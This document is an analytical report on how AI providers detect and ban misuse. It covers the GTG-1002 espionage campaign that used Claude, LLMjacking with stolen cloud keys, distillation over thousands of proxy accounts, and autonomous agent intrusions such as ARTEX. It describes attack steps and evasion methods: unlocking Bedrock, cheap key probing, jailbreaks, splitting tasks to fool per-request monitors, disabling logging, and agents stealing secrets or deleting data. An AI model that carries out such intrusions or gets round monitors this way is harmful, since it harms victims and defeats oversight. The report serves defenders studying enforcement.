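Closing an account with Anthropic also doesn't remove the hackers' access to a victim's network. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account that the hackers could use to return. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions had achieved their goals. For those victims, the attack had already reached its saturation point, and the useful part of Anthropic's response was the warning that somebody was inside their systems. Anthropic notified the affected organisations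 during the ten-day investigation but hasn't published the dates.

Without dates for the successful intrusions, it's impossible to say how many of them faster bans would have prevented. If they all came before the first alarm, even an instant ban would have been too late, and only earlier detection or blocking requests as they arrived could have prevented them. If some came during the ten days of investigation, the enforcement delay was partly to blame. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the failed attacks failed because it closed the accounts, rather than because of the targets' defences or Claude's mistakes.

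The response window can't be calculated either. The first confirmed attack came at most two weeks before detection, but the group may have used Claude earlier, for instance to test its control program. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of hacking techniques, dates the campaign only to September 2025. An account that was active from the first confirmed attack until the end of the investigation could have lasted up to 24 days, while others may have lasted a few hours. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of accounts or how many requests it answered on each before the ban. The total over ten days was almost certainly far below 2.6 million requests, a figure that assumes a constant peak rate of three a second and ignores the group's evenings and weekends off.

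### Doubts about the evidence

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's report, and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes the accusation that it was "made up". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. He added that the techniques were all standard and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has agreements. That may have helped potential victims, but it wouldn't let outsiders check the tempo or the 80 to 90 per cent figure, because both depend on Anthropic's own logs.

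Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often people had to intervene, where the model made things up and which tasks AI had sped up. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much faster the attack could have gone. The two timed examples help, but Anthropic doesn't say how typical they are.

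In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get such obedient work out of models that frustrate everyone else. The article also raises the question of whether the automation was useful if so few of the attacks succeeded, and whether traditional methods would have done better. At most four of about 30 attempts succeeded, or roughly 13 per cent. However, a low success rate matters less to an attacker when each extra target takes a few minutes of an operator's time. If the automation let the group try ten times as many targets, it could have had more successes in total even with a much lower rate.

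Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that the attackers wanted to be seen. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be detected. If she is right, we can learn little from the case about whether volume exposes attackers who are trying to hide. But Graham testified that the group disguised its traffic and spread its work over many accounts, which it had little reason to do if it wanted publicity. It might still have expected to be caught eventually and wanted only enough time to finish.

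### An extortion campaign with more human direction

In August 2025, a month before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped to break into networks, sorted the stolen data, worked out how much each victim could pay and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

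Anthropic later wrote that people were "very much still in the loop" in the extortion case, whereas GTG-1002 intervened much less often. The difference may be smaller than that suggests. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein as saying at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in that case. Both statements can be true if Claude took part in every stage while the criminal kept directing it.

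The extortion campaign, which had more human direction, seems to have reached more victims than GTG-1002's, at least 17 compared with at most four. The choice of targets probably explains much of the difference. The extortionist had Claude scan thousands of the gateways employees use to log in to work networks remotely, and attacked organisations that turned out to be vulnerable. GTG-1002 chose its targets in advance, and they included large technology companies and government agencies, which tend to be better defended.

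Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts too, and began work on a classifier for this kind of activity. By then the extortionist had the data and could keep threatening the victims without Claude. The ransom notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, much shorter than the ten days Anthropic later spent tracing GTG-1002.

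## A stolen cloud account and 200,000 requests in two minutes

In May 2026, somebody used a stolen key to a cloud account to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) calls the attack LLMjacking, the theft of AI computing that is billed to the victim. The rate was about 1,700 requests a second, more than 500 times the three a second used earlier to illustrate the espionage campaign. A person typing one request a minute, without sleeping, would need about 139 days to send that many. At the same rate, the attacker would have sent about six million requests in an hour.

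### How the attacker unlocked the models

CrowdStrike, a security company, doesn't name the victim or the cloud service, but the commands it lists match those of Bedrock, which gives Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers access to models from Anthropic and other developers. The attacker had a long-term access key, which works like a password for programs. They first looked up which account the key belonged to and ran harmless commands to see what it allowed. They then tried to use a model and got several errors, one of them because nobody had filled in the form that customers must submit before using certain models.

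The attacker next used the key to create temporary credentials with an administrator policy attached, and named the session to look like an ordinary login. The new credentials had the same permissions as the stolen identity, according to CrowdStrike, so that identity must already have been powerful. The main gain was probably access to the administrative website, where the attacker seems to have submitted the form before the flood of requests began.

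The form asks for an organisation's name, its website and a reason for wanting the models. A thief can make up these details or use a real organisation's. Sysdig, another security company, called the requirement a "speed bump" in 2024 and wrote that cloud providers usually grant access quickly after such a request.

### Requests sent and requests answered

CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of the 200,000 requests the models answered, and the number could be far lower. Some requests drew a wide range of validation errors, which the service returns when it rejects a request as invalid. Others contained only one or a few tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and CrowdStrike thinks the attacker used these to check that the service was still working.

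Token limits may have stopped many of the rest. In Sysdig's 2024 example, a customer using Claude 2 on Bedrock could process at most 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. A sample request for a short story took 316 tokens, including the answer. Under those limits, four regions could have answered about 12,700 such requests in two minutes, or 6 per cent of the 200,000. The victim's limits in 2026 may have been much higher, and the attacker used many models and regions, so this only illustrates how far the number of requests answered can fall below the number sent.

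CrowdStrike believes that most of the requests came from the attacker's own customers through a proxy, a program that relays other people's traffic. But reaching 1,700 requests a second would take about 100,000 people, each typing one request a minute. Software probably produced much of the traffic, perhaps by resending failed requests.

The cost is also unknown. In a blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) claims "large-scale financial and operational impact" without giving a sum. In a 2024 experiment by the security company Permiso, about 75,000 answers cost roughly $3,500, or just under five cents each. At that price, the attacker's requests would have cost the victim about $9,300 if the models had answered all of them. CrowdStrike sells services for detecting this kind of attack, and its report ends with several pages about its products, so its vague claim of large damage deserves some caution.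 Its description of the attacker's commands is more convincing because it is specific and closely resembles what other companies have observed.

### What throttling did

Throttling, the automatic enforcement of a rate limit, was the first defence to slow the attacker. CrowdStrike found only a small number of requests in the logs after throttling began. No reviewer could have made a decision that quickly, or even read the 1,700 requests that arrived in the first second.

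The limit probably saved the victim a lot of money. At Permiso's price, an hour of answered requests at the same rate would have cost about $280,000. Because each answer is billed, a limit that cuts answers by 99 per cent cuts the cost by about as much. The limit would be less useful against someone who needed only 90 answers, since even a heavily throttled account could soon supply them.

Throttling also leaves the attacker with access to the account. An honest company whose product suddenly became popular could reach the same limit, so reaching it doesn't prove abuse. CrowdStrike doesn't say when anyone cancelled the stolen key or the temporary credentials, so we can't calculate the response window. The two minutes are only how long the requests ran before the limit took effect.

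The attacker's customers may still have received answers after the traffic fell. In 2024, Sysdig found evidence that thieves were using a free program called OAI Reverse Proxy, which can manage many stolen accounts together. If one account stops working, the operator can send the traffic through another.

### Forty-two days with a decoy key

Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in 2024 after thieves stole cloud credentials from a computer. They had broken in through a known flaw in Laravel, a tool for building websites. They had a script that tested credentials against ten AI services. On Bedrock, they requested an answer with a maximum length of minus one token. The resulting error showed that the credentials could be used to access the model, without running up a bill that might alert the owner.

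Sysdig calculated that such a theft could cost a victim over $46,000 a day in the worst case, with the thief using the full token limit in four regions around the clock. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported 61,000 requests in three hours on 11 July 2024, or between five and six a second. The 2026 burst was about 300 times as fast, though it lasted only two minutes.

Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* gives the clearest record of how long a thief can keep using a stolen cloud account. The company had seen several of these thefts, but none of the victims had kept records of what the thieves asked the models. So it set up an AWS account that kept full records and deliberately published a key to it on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

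| Date in 2024 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 25 June | Permiso published the key. Strangers tried it within minutes, and AWS warned Permiso the same day. |
| 1 August | AWS restricted the key, but the restrictions didn't cover Bedrock. |
| 5 August | One attacker's requests rose into the thousands. |
| 6 August | AWS blocked further use of Bedrock, about 35 hours after the rise began. |

The response window was 42 days. The enforcement delay depends on which signal should have triggered action. It was also 42 days counted from the first warning, but five days from the first restrictions and 35 hours from the surge. During the last two days the models answered more than 75,000 requests, roughly one every two seconds. That rate was a tiny fraction of the rate in the 2026 flood, but the slower requests may have produced more answers because nothing stopped them for a day and a half.

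AWS objected to the experiment, telling Krebs on Security (2024) that the researchers had ignored basic security practices and chosen not to act on its warning. This is a fair point about the 42 days, since a customer who cancelled the key on 25 June would have shut the thieves out almost at once. It is less persuasive about the 35 hours, when AWS was acting without the customer's help. Permiso describes that process as automated, so automation alone didn't make the response fast. AWS later closed the gap in its restrictions, extending them on 2 October to several of the Bedrock commands that the thieves had used, according to SC Media.

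Other tests also suggest that a customer has only minutes to cancel an exposed key. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra reports that the security company Entro leaked working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case. Entro had set the permissions so that nobody could run a model, and getting an answer from one would have taken longer. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), from the small independent blog CyberDesserts, found that thieves tested most harvested AWS keys in under 90 seconds. That time seems to be measured from when a thief collects the key, so the lower figure doesn't show that thieves have become faster since the earlier tests.

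### Who can shut the thief out

Closing an account is reasonable when its owner is breaking the rules, but in these cases the owner is the victim. Closing the cloud account could take down the victim's website and databases along with the stolen AI access, while the thief would lose one key and might have others. A narrower measure, such as AWS's block on Bedrock, still stops the victim from using the models. Sysdig notes that even without a ban, the thief can lock the owner out by using up the account's limits.

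The provider therefore has good reason to warn the customer before taking drastic action, but a warning works only if somebody reads it and acts. If it arrives after everyone has gone home, a thief who tries a key within 17 minutes can use it all night.

The information needed to recognise the abuse is also divided between companies. The cloud provider can see how many requests a key sends and where they come from. The victim receives the bill and can look up much of the same information, but Bedrock's logs omit the text of requests and answers by default. Customers can turn on fuller logging, though many thieves check for it. OAI Reverse Proxy avoids keys with fuller logging enabled unless its operator changes the setting, and Sysdig saw some thieves switch the logging off.

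The model's developer knows most about jailbreaks, but the customer's account is with the cloud provider. In the Permiso experiment, Anthropic received the full record of conversations on 15 August, nine days after AWS had blocked the thief. Most victims would have had no such record to share. Almost all of the conversations were sexual role-play, and some depicted child sexual abuse. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of the jailbreaks and was working on repairs, while AWS said the jailbreaks weren't specific to its version of the models. Permiso could read the conversations, AWS could block the key and Anthropic could make the model harder to jailbreak, but Permiso met the other two separately, and only after the block.

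Even with the full text, a reviewer would struggle to judge a stolen key as if it were one user, because it can carry requests from many strangers. Sysdig found one student at a Russian university using stolen access for help with a degree project on chatbots. A reviewer who averaged that student's requests with violent role-play from the same account would misjudge both. Sysdig says some buyers have already been banned by an AI company and others live in countries under sanctions. Cancelling the victim's key doesn't ban any of these people, who can return as soon as the reseller has another key.

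CrowdStrike similarly argues that each request looks legitimate on its own and that only the pattern and speed reveal the thief. This claim helps CrowdStrike sell its monitoring service, but Permiso's experience suggests it is true. The May 2026 attacker was fast enough to hit a simple rate limit, but someone sending one request every two seconds might look like an ordinary business customer.

### Suing the resellers

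In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people connected with a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter AI services and sold the access. Some members wrote the tools, others supplied them to buyers, and the buyers made the images. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on.

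In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants in a lawsuit. They appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that they used stolen keys to create thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft was still trying to identify some of the other people allegedly involved.

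A lawsuit can reach parts of an operation that an account ban can't. The complaint describes proxies that used several companies' AI services, and one proxy used what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Some of the network's traffic passed through computers at AWS and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. If Microsoft had cancelled only its own customers' stolen keys, the resellers could have kept using the other companies' services. The first court filing also helped Microsoft learn more about who was running the network.

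But Microsoft took more than two months after its first filing to name four defendants, most of whom live far from the American court. Microsoft says that seizing the website disrupted the network and may deter others. As evidence, it cites members blaming one another online and in emails to its lawyers, which suggests they were worried but doesn't show how much stolen traffic stopped. The tools are also easy to replace. In its complaint, Microsoft mentions the same OAI Reverse Proxy that Sysdig and Permiso had found in thefts from AWS customers, and anyone can download it. Fifteen months after Microsoft named the four defendants, the attacker in CrowdStrike's report was probably relaying customers' requests through a stolen account in much the same way.

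## Distillation campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

Resellers also open their own accounts under false names, and some of their biggest customers appear to be AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. An exchange is presumably a request and its answer, so these figures count answered requests, while the 200,000 figure for the stolen cloud account counts requests sent.

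Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services. They wanted training data on Claude's strongest skills, such as writing software, using tools and reasoning through problems. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to reward a model during training. Most of these requests would have looked ordinary coming from any other customer.

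### Busy networks, quiet accounts

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. If they had all lasted 60 days, the accounts together would have sent about three requests a second, the same rate as in the espionage example. The average account would have sent 11 a day, which a programmer using Claude Code could easily exceed in a morning.

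The overall average doesn't show how the companies distributed traffic across accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, according to Anthropic. If that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall figure. Some accounts may have sent tens of thousands of requests and others almost none. Anthropic hasn't published the distribution, so we can't tell how many accounts a simple per-account limit would have caught.

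The later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity by seven Chinese developers since February. Between May and July, Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, the most it has measured, and over 23 million to Moonshot. It attributes over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, or ten a second, the same rate as the script in the first calculation. For four of the campaigns, Anthropic gives enough detail to calculate the average number of exchanges per account.

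| Company and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts each averaged one exchange every 100 seconds, day and night. A person couldn't keep up that pace, but an honest customer's coding agent might well send 860 requests in a day. Moonshot's accounts were much less active. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A reviewer who opened one of those accounts would therefore have found real customers' requests for help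 with real tasks.

Other American developers have reported the same problem. According to The Hacker News, Google disrupted attempts to copy its Gemini models' reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts. OpenAI has warned about distillation since early 2025. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses six companies and lists models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as targets alongside Claude.

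### What the accused companies and critics say

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published the February accusations. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the American agencies' accusations groundless and a smear, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

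The numbers therefore come almost entirely from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic has high confidence in its attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their services. The agencies' advisory adds some support, but the agencies may have drawn on the developers' information, and at least one of the advisory's dates is wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

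Much of the outside criticism is about whether distillation is wrong. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic says that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Rowe, in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*, reports the view that distillation is good for competition because it stops any one company from getting too far ahead. Others said that a copy can catch up with the original but never overtake it. None of this affects the enforcement problem, which is that the campaigns continued even though Anthropic had forbidden them and was closing accounts.

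### How much capacity a ban removes

One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account in such a network, a new one took its place. The effect of the bans therefore depends on how long an account lasts and how quickly the network replaces it.

Suppose an account survives for a time *L* and the attacker needs a time *s* to replace it. Each cycle lasts *L* + *s*, and the attacker goes without the account for *s* of that time. If the bans fall at different times, they remove on average a share

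*s*/(*L* + *s*)

of the network's capacity. The values in the table are illustrative, since no developer has published real ones.

| An account survives for | A replacement takes | Capacity removed | Bans per day in a network of 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 1 hour | 0.6% | 2,800 |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 4% | 19,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 240,000 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 50% | 1,400 |

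In the first case, the developer closes 2,800 accounts a day, but the network loses almost no capacity because only about 120 of its 20,000 places are empty at any moment. Cutting the accounts' life to an hour would halve the network's capacity, but it would take 240,000 bans a day, nearly four times as many as Anthropic averaged across its service in the first half of 2026. If each replacement took a week, the developer could halve capacity with only 1,400 bans a day. Against a large network, making accounts harder to replace can therefore achieve much more than closing them faster.

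In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. By September it could also require users to prove their identity after signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned those who failed.

A network with spare accounts can avoid most of this delay until the spares run out. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider tries to block them. With *s* close to zero, bans remove almost no capacity, but they still cost the attacker money. If a replacement account costs $5, again only for illustration, an account that supplies 670 answers before its ban adds less than a cent to the cost of each answer, while one that supplies ten adds 50 cents. For 16 million answers,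 the accounts would cost about $120,000 in the first case and $8 million in the second. A quick ban can therefore make distillation unattractive even if the attacker always has another account ready.

The formula also assumes that the developer closes accounts one by one. If the developer closes a whole network at once, capacity falls to zero until replacements arrive. A network that could open 100 accounts an hour would need 50 hours to replace 5,000. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic doesn't say how quickly, or whether the second pool could carry all the traffic. Some of the accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, so several companies may have been sharing the cost of keeping spare accounts.

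Bans like these close accounts but don't end the response window, because the attacker still has access. DeepSeek's February total was 150,000 exchanges, and in July it passed that number about every four hours. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the later total includes requests DeepSeek relayed from its own customers. Even so, neither the bans nor the publicity in February seems to have kept the company away.

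### Finding the accounts as a group

A developer can see all the accounts on its service, and accounts run by the same group often have something in common. The accounts DeepSeek used shared payment methods, had identical patterns of activity and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic took this as a sign that software was dividing the work among the accounts. It could also trace some of them to particular DeepSeek researchers through request metadata.

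Repeated wording is another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of businesses might send something similar, but in the distillation campaigns, variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. If 500 accounts each send a prompt 60 times, a check across the service finds 30,000 uses, while a check on any one account finds only 60.

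Innocent customers can also share these features. A university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card, and a software company may attach the same long instruction to every request from its users. A developer that closed every group of accounts with a shared card or prompt would cut off many innocent customers, so it needs several consistent clues. The NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest others, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and subscriptions used far more than one person would need.

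Collecting this evidence takes time. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a proxy network so that it can act against all the accounts together instead of banning them individually. The accounts keep receiving answers until it acts, and at Alibaba's busiest, one more day of investigation would have meant almost three million more answers. The wait is probably worthwhile against distillation, because that day's answers were only about 2 per cent of Alibaba's three-month total, whereas a ban that missed half the accounts would have left half the capacity in place. Waiting is much harder to justify if one of the accounts may belong to somebody who needs only a few more answers to hurt people.

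The best result so far is probably Anthropic's discovery of MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This let Anthropic follow the whole process. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 13 million exchanges came after the discovery or how soon it closed the accounts. When it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch may have required little more than changing the model's name in a program. If a developer planned to strengthen a new model's safeguards in the weeks after release, a customer like this would already be using the model by then.

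By September, Anthropic had also linked MiniMax to a shell company that sells access to American models and appears to exist to collect customers' exchanges with them. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Closing accounts does little to stop such purchases, since the buyer may never have had an account and the answers have already left Anthropic's systems.

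Zhipu, by contrast, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but changed its target when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought these models had weaker safeguards. They used Claude mainly to grade the other model's answers, so each company could see only part of the operation. Anthropic shares technical clues with other developers and cloud providers, and the American agencies recommend comparing activity across companies.

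### Making the answers less useful

Anthropic has since changed Claude to give customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful to distillers as training material. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company also restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and limits persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

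Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the new methods cut the data taken by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent, which seems to be a much larger effect than the earlier bans had. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, so we can't separate the bans' effect from that of the other measures, but the reduction is in reasoning data, which several of the new measures protect directly. The Straits Times reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with a billion requests a day could still wrongly flag up to a million of them daily.

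The result is less reassuring because Anthropic can count only what it detects, as in the espionage case, and because what remains could still be useful. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 15 million, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined. In its own experiments, Anthropic got substantial gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected, though it doesn't say how many fewer.

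### From training data to dangerous answers

Distillers need many answers, but the novice in the earlier example needed only 90. The average account in the February campaigns supplied more than seven times that number, so a single account could be enough for such a novice, and how fast the network replaced it would make little difference. The account would also show none of the repetition or coordinated timing that exposed the distillers.

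However, dangerous requests are often recognisable from their content. A request for help making a pathogen can trigger a classifier the first time someone sends it. A request to analyse business data is harmless however often a distiller sends it, so Anthropic has to look for a pattern across many requests. The methods that found MiniMax are therefore least needed for openly dangerous questions and could be most useful when someone divides a dangerous project into questions that look harmless.

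Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assembled difficult questions about biology and computer security that safety-trained models consistently refuse, then tested whether monitors could recognise attempts to get the answers indirectly. Monitors that judged each request separately had much more trouble when an attacker divided up the task. Brown and colleagues propose a monitor that keeps a user's past requests and answers, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. They consider the approach promising, but it depends on a stable account or identifier for each user.

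If a proxy network spreads one customer's requests over many accounts, each account's memory contains only a fragment of the project. A developer could join the fragments by linking the accounts, but the links that Anthropic found came from thousands or millions of exchanges, and ninety questions on different subjects offer much less to match.

Anyone who can pay a proxy can use the network, including people with much worse intentions than distillation. The proxy also replaces banned accounts for them, so the days of delay that identity checks add in the safety case might disappear. But when Anthropic closes a network because of distillation, it also shuts out all the other customers, and could stop a dangerous user it had never noticed.

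Distillation can also lead to dangerous misuse more directly, because the new model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's research, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or computer-security tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about either subject. The most worrying example is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which a US government centre judged the most capable open-weights model yet for cyberattacks, according to The Tribune. It's unclear how much of that ability came from distillation. People can download an open-weights model and run it on their own computers, so the developer has no account to close.

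## Intrusions by AI agents that finish in minutes

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft published an account of an earlier attack in which an AI agent began copying secrets from a cloud account five minutes after it started looking for a way in. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes is the time for one observed case, so it may be far from typical.

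Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched public code on GitHub and found a client secret, a password that a program uses to log in. The agent used the secret to sign in to Microsoft's cloud and requested data from Key Vault, where customers store passwords and encryption keys. Some requests failed because they named the wrong version of the service. About 28 seconds later, the agent tried again with the right version and got the data without human help.

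Permiso's experiment showed that thieves were already quick to find leaked keys. In Microsoft's case, the software also decided what to do once it was inside, which used to be a person's job.

### From one instruction to a break-in

The agent in Microsoft's case ran on ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* (2026) summarises Microsoft's analysis of it. A person gives ARTEX a target, and a model breaks the job into goals that the program can check. A planner agent reads a record of everything found so far and issues short instructions. Worker agents carry these out with hacking tools and add the results to the record, and the planner then chooses the next step. This continues until the agents reach the goal or a set limit. A final agent then writes a report on how to repeat the attack.

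The agents can find passwords without a special tool. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for detecting leaked credentials, tested ARTEX on a simulated code collection with nine hidden credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that was deleted in the next change after it was added. It started searching within 13 seconds, even when the prompt only asked for a general security review. But the model refused to use the credentials it found. A refusal can stop an attack at this stage, when even a very fast ban would probably come too late.

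CrowdStrike has described four groups that used Claude Code in attacks between May and August 2026. One group broke into at least 15 health organisations in Argentina and took medical records from at least one, according to Infobae's *Hoy el peligro real de la IA no es Terminator* (2026). The attacker used two Claude Code agents, one to choose the next step from a prepared plan and the other to carry it out. In one of the attacks, the agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt to get in. Seventeen minutes later, it had five password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse. These timings come from a Russian news article, *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026).

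The same article reports that an agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoys, which are fake systems that attract hackers so that defenders can watch them. The decoy logged 94 events, about one every eight seconds, and none contained a syntax error. The case is good evidence of the agent's speed but poor evidence of harm, because Amazon wants hackers to get into its decoys and no customer lost anything.

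In July, Sysdig described an attacker it calls JADEPUFFER. Microsoft considers the case the first documented automated ransomware extortion, and later traced the destruction of an Azure customer's data to the same attacker. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the attacker used two stolen logins belonging to programs. It used one to run more than 300 successful searches of the victim's systems over about 15.5 hours, and the other to try more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes, including over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts.

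The times in these reports measure different things, so the shortest doesn't necessarily belong to the fastest attacker.

| Case | Time | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Key Vault case | 5 minutes | First search for leaked secrets | Start of the data theft |
| JADEPUFFER in Azure | About 7 minutes | Start of the main deletions | End of the main deletions |
| Amazon's decoy | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Start of the attack | End of the attack |
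| Argentine health organisation | About 17.5 minutes | First attempt blocked | Theft of five password hashes |
| Some ARTEX attacks reported by the FBI | Under 3 hours | Choice of target | Privileged access |

Some attacks take much longer. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an attack at Barracuda, a security company, that started from an unused cloud key and spread to about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it.

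Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking hackers, said that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX can exceed 1,500. He also told SiliconANGLE about an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. These agents are roughly 30 to 40 times as fast as a person, but far slower than the thief with the stolen cloud account. At 1,500 commands an hour, an agent runs one every 2.4 seconds, and the thief sent about 4,000 requests in 2.4 seconds. A limit that stopped the thief within two minutes might never affect such an agent, even though the agent could do far more damage.

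### Which company could have banned the attacker

Coverage of Microsoft's five-minute case, Amazon's decoy and JADEPUFFER doesn't name the models behind the agents. ARTEX can use almost any language model, including open-weights models with their safeguards removed. We therefore can't tell whether any developer could see these attacks, let alone when it acted.

kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* (2026) reports that all four groups that used Claude Code got past the safeguards of commercial models, and that one of them reached Claude through a Chinese proxy service. If the Argentine attacker's two agents also ran on Claude, as seems likely, their requests passed through a service whose operator could have blocked them or closed the account. The coverage doesn't report whether Anthropic noticed, or when it banned anyone. CrowdStrike published its findings on 21 October, about seven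 weeks after the end of the period it studied, but may have told Anthropic much earlier.

An attacker can also run Claude Code with another company's model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) describes a thief who ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model and used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for some Claude Code sessions. Anthropic would normally have no record of what the thief asked those models. The thief also reportedly asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that sell Korean data. If the model was Claude, Anthropic may have seen the attempt to sell the data without seeing the theft.

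A company that does receive an agent's requests may be able to see much of the attacker's campaign. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon ran decoys that imitated popular AI services, and attackers' agents sent them requests containing records of their own campaigns. This is consistent with the design of ARTEX, whose planner needs the other agents' findings before it can choose the next step. GTG-1002, by contrast, kept the overall plan in its own control program and gave Claude small jobs. A model's developer might therefore recognise an ARTEX attack more easily, at least if the planner and the workers all use the same company's model.

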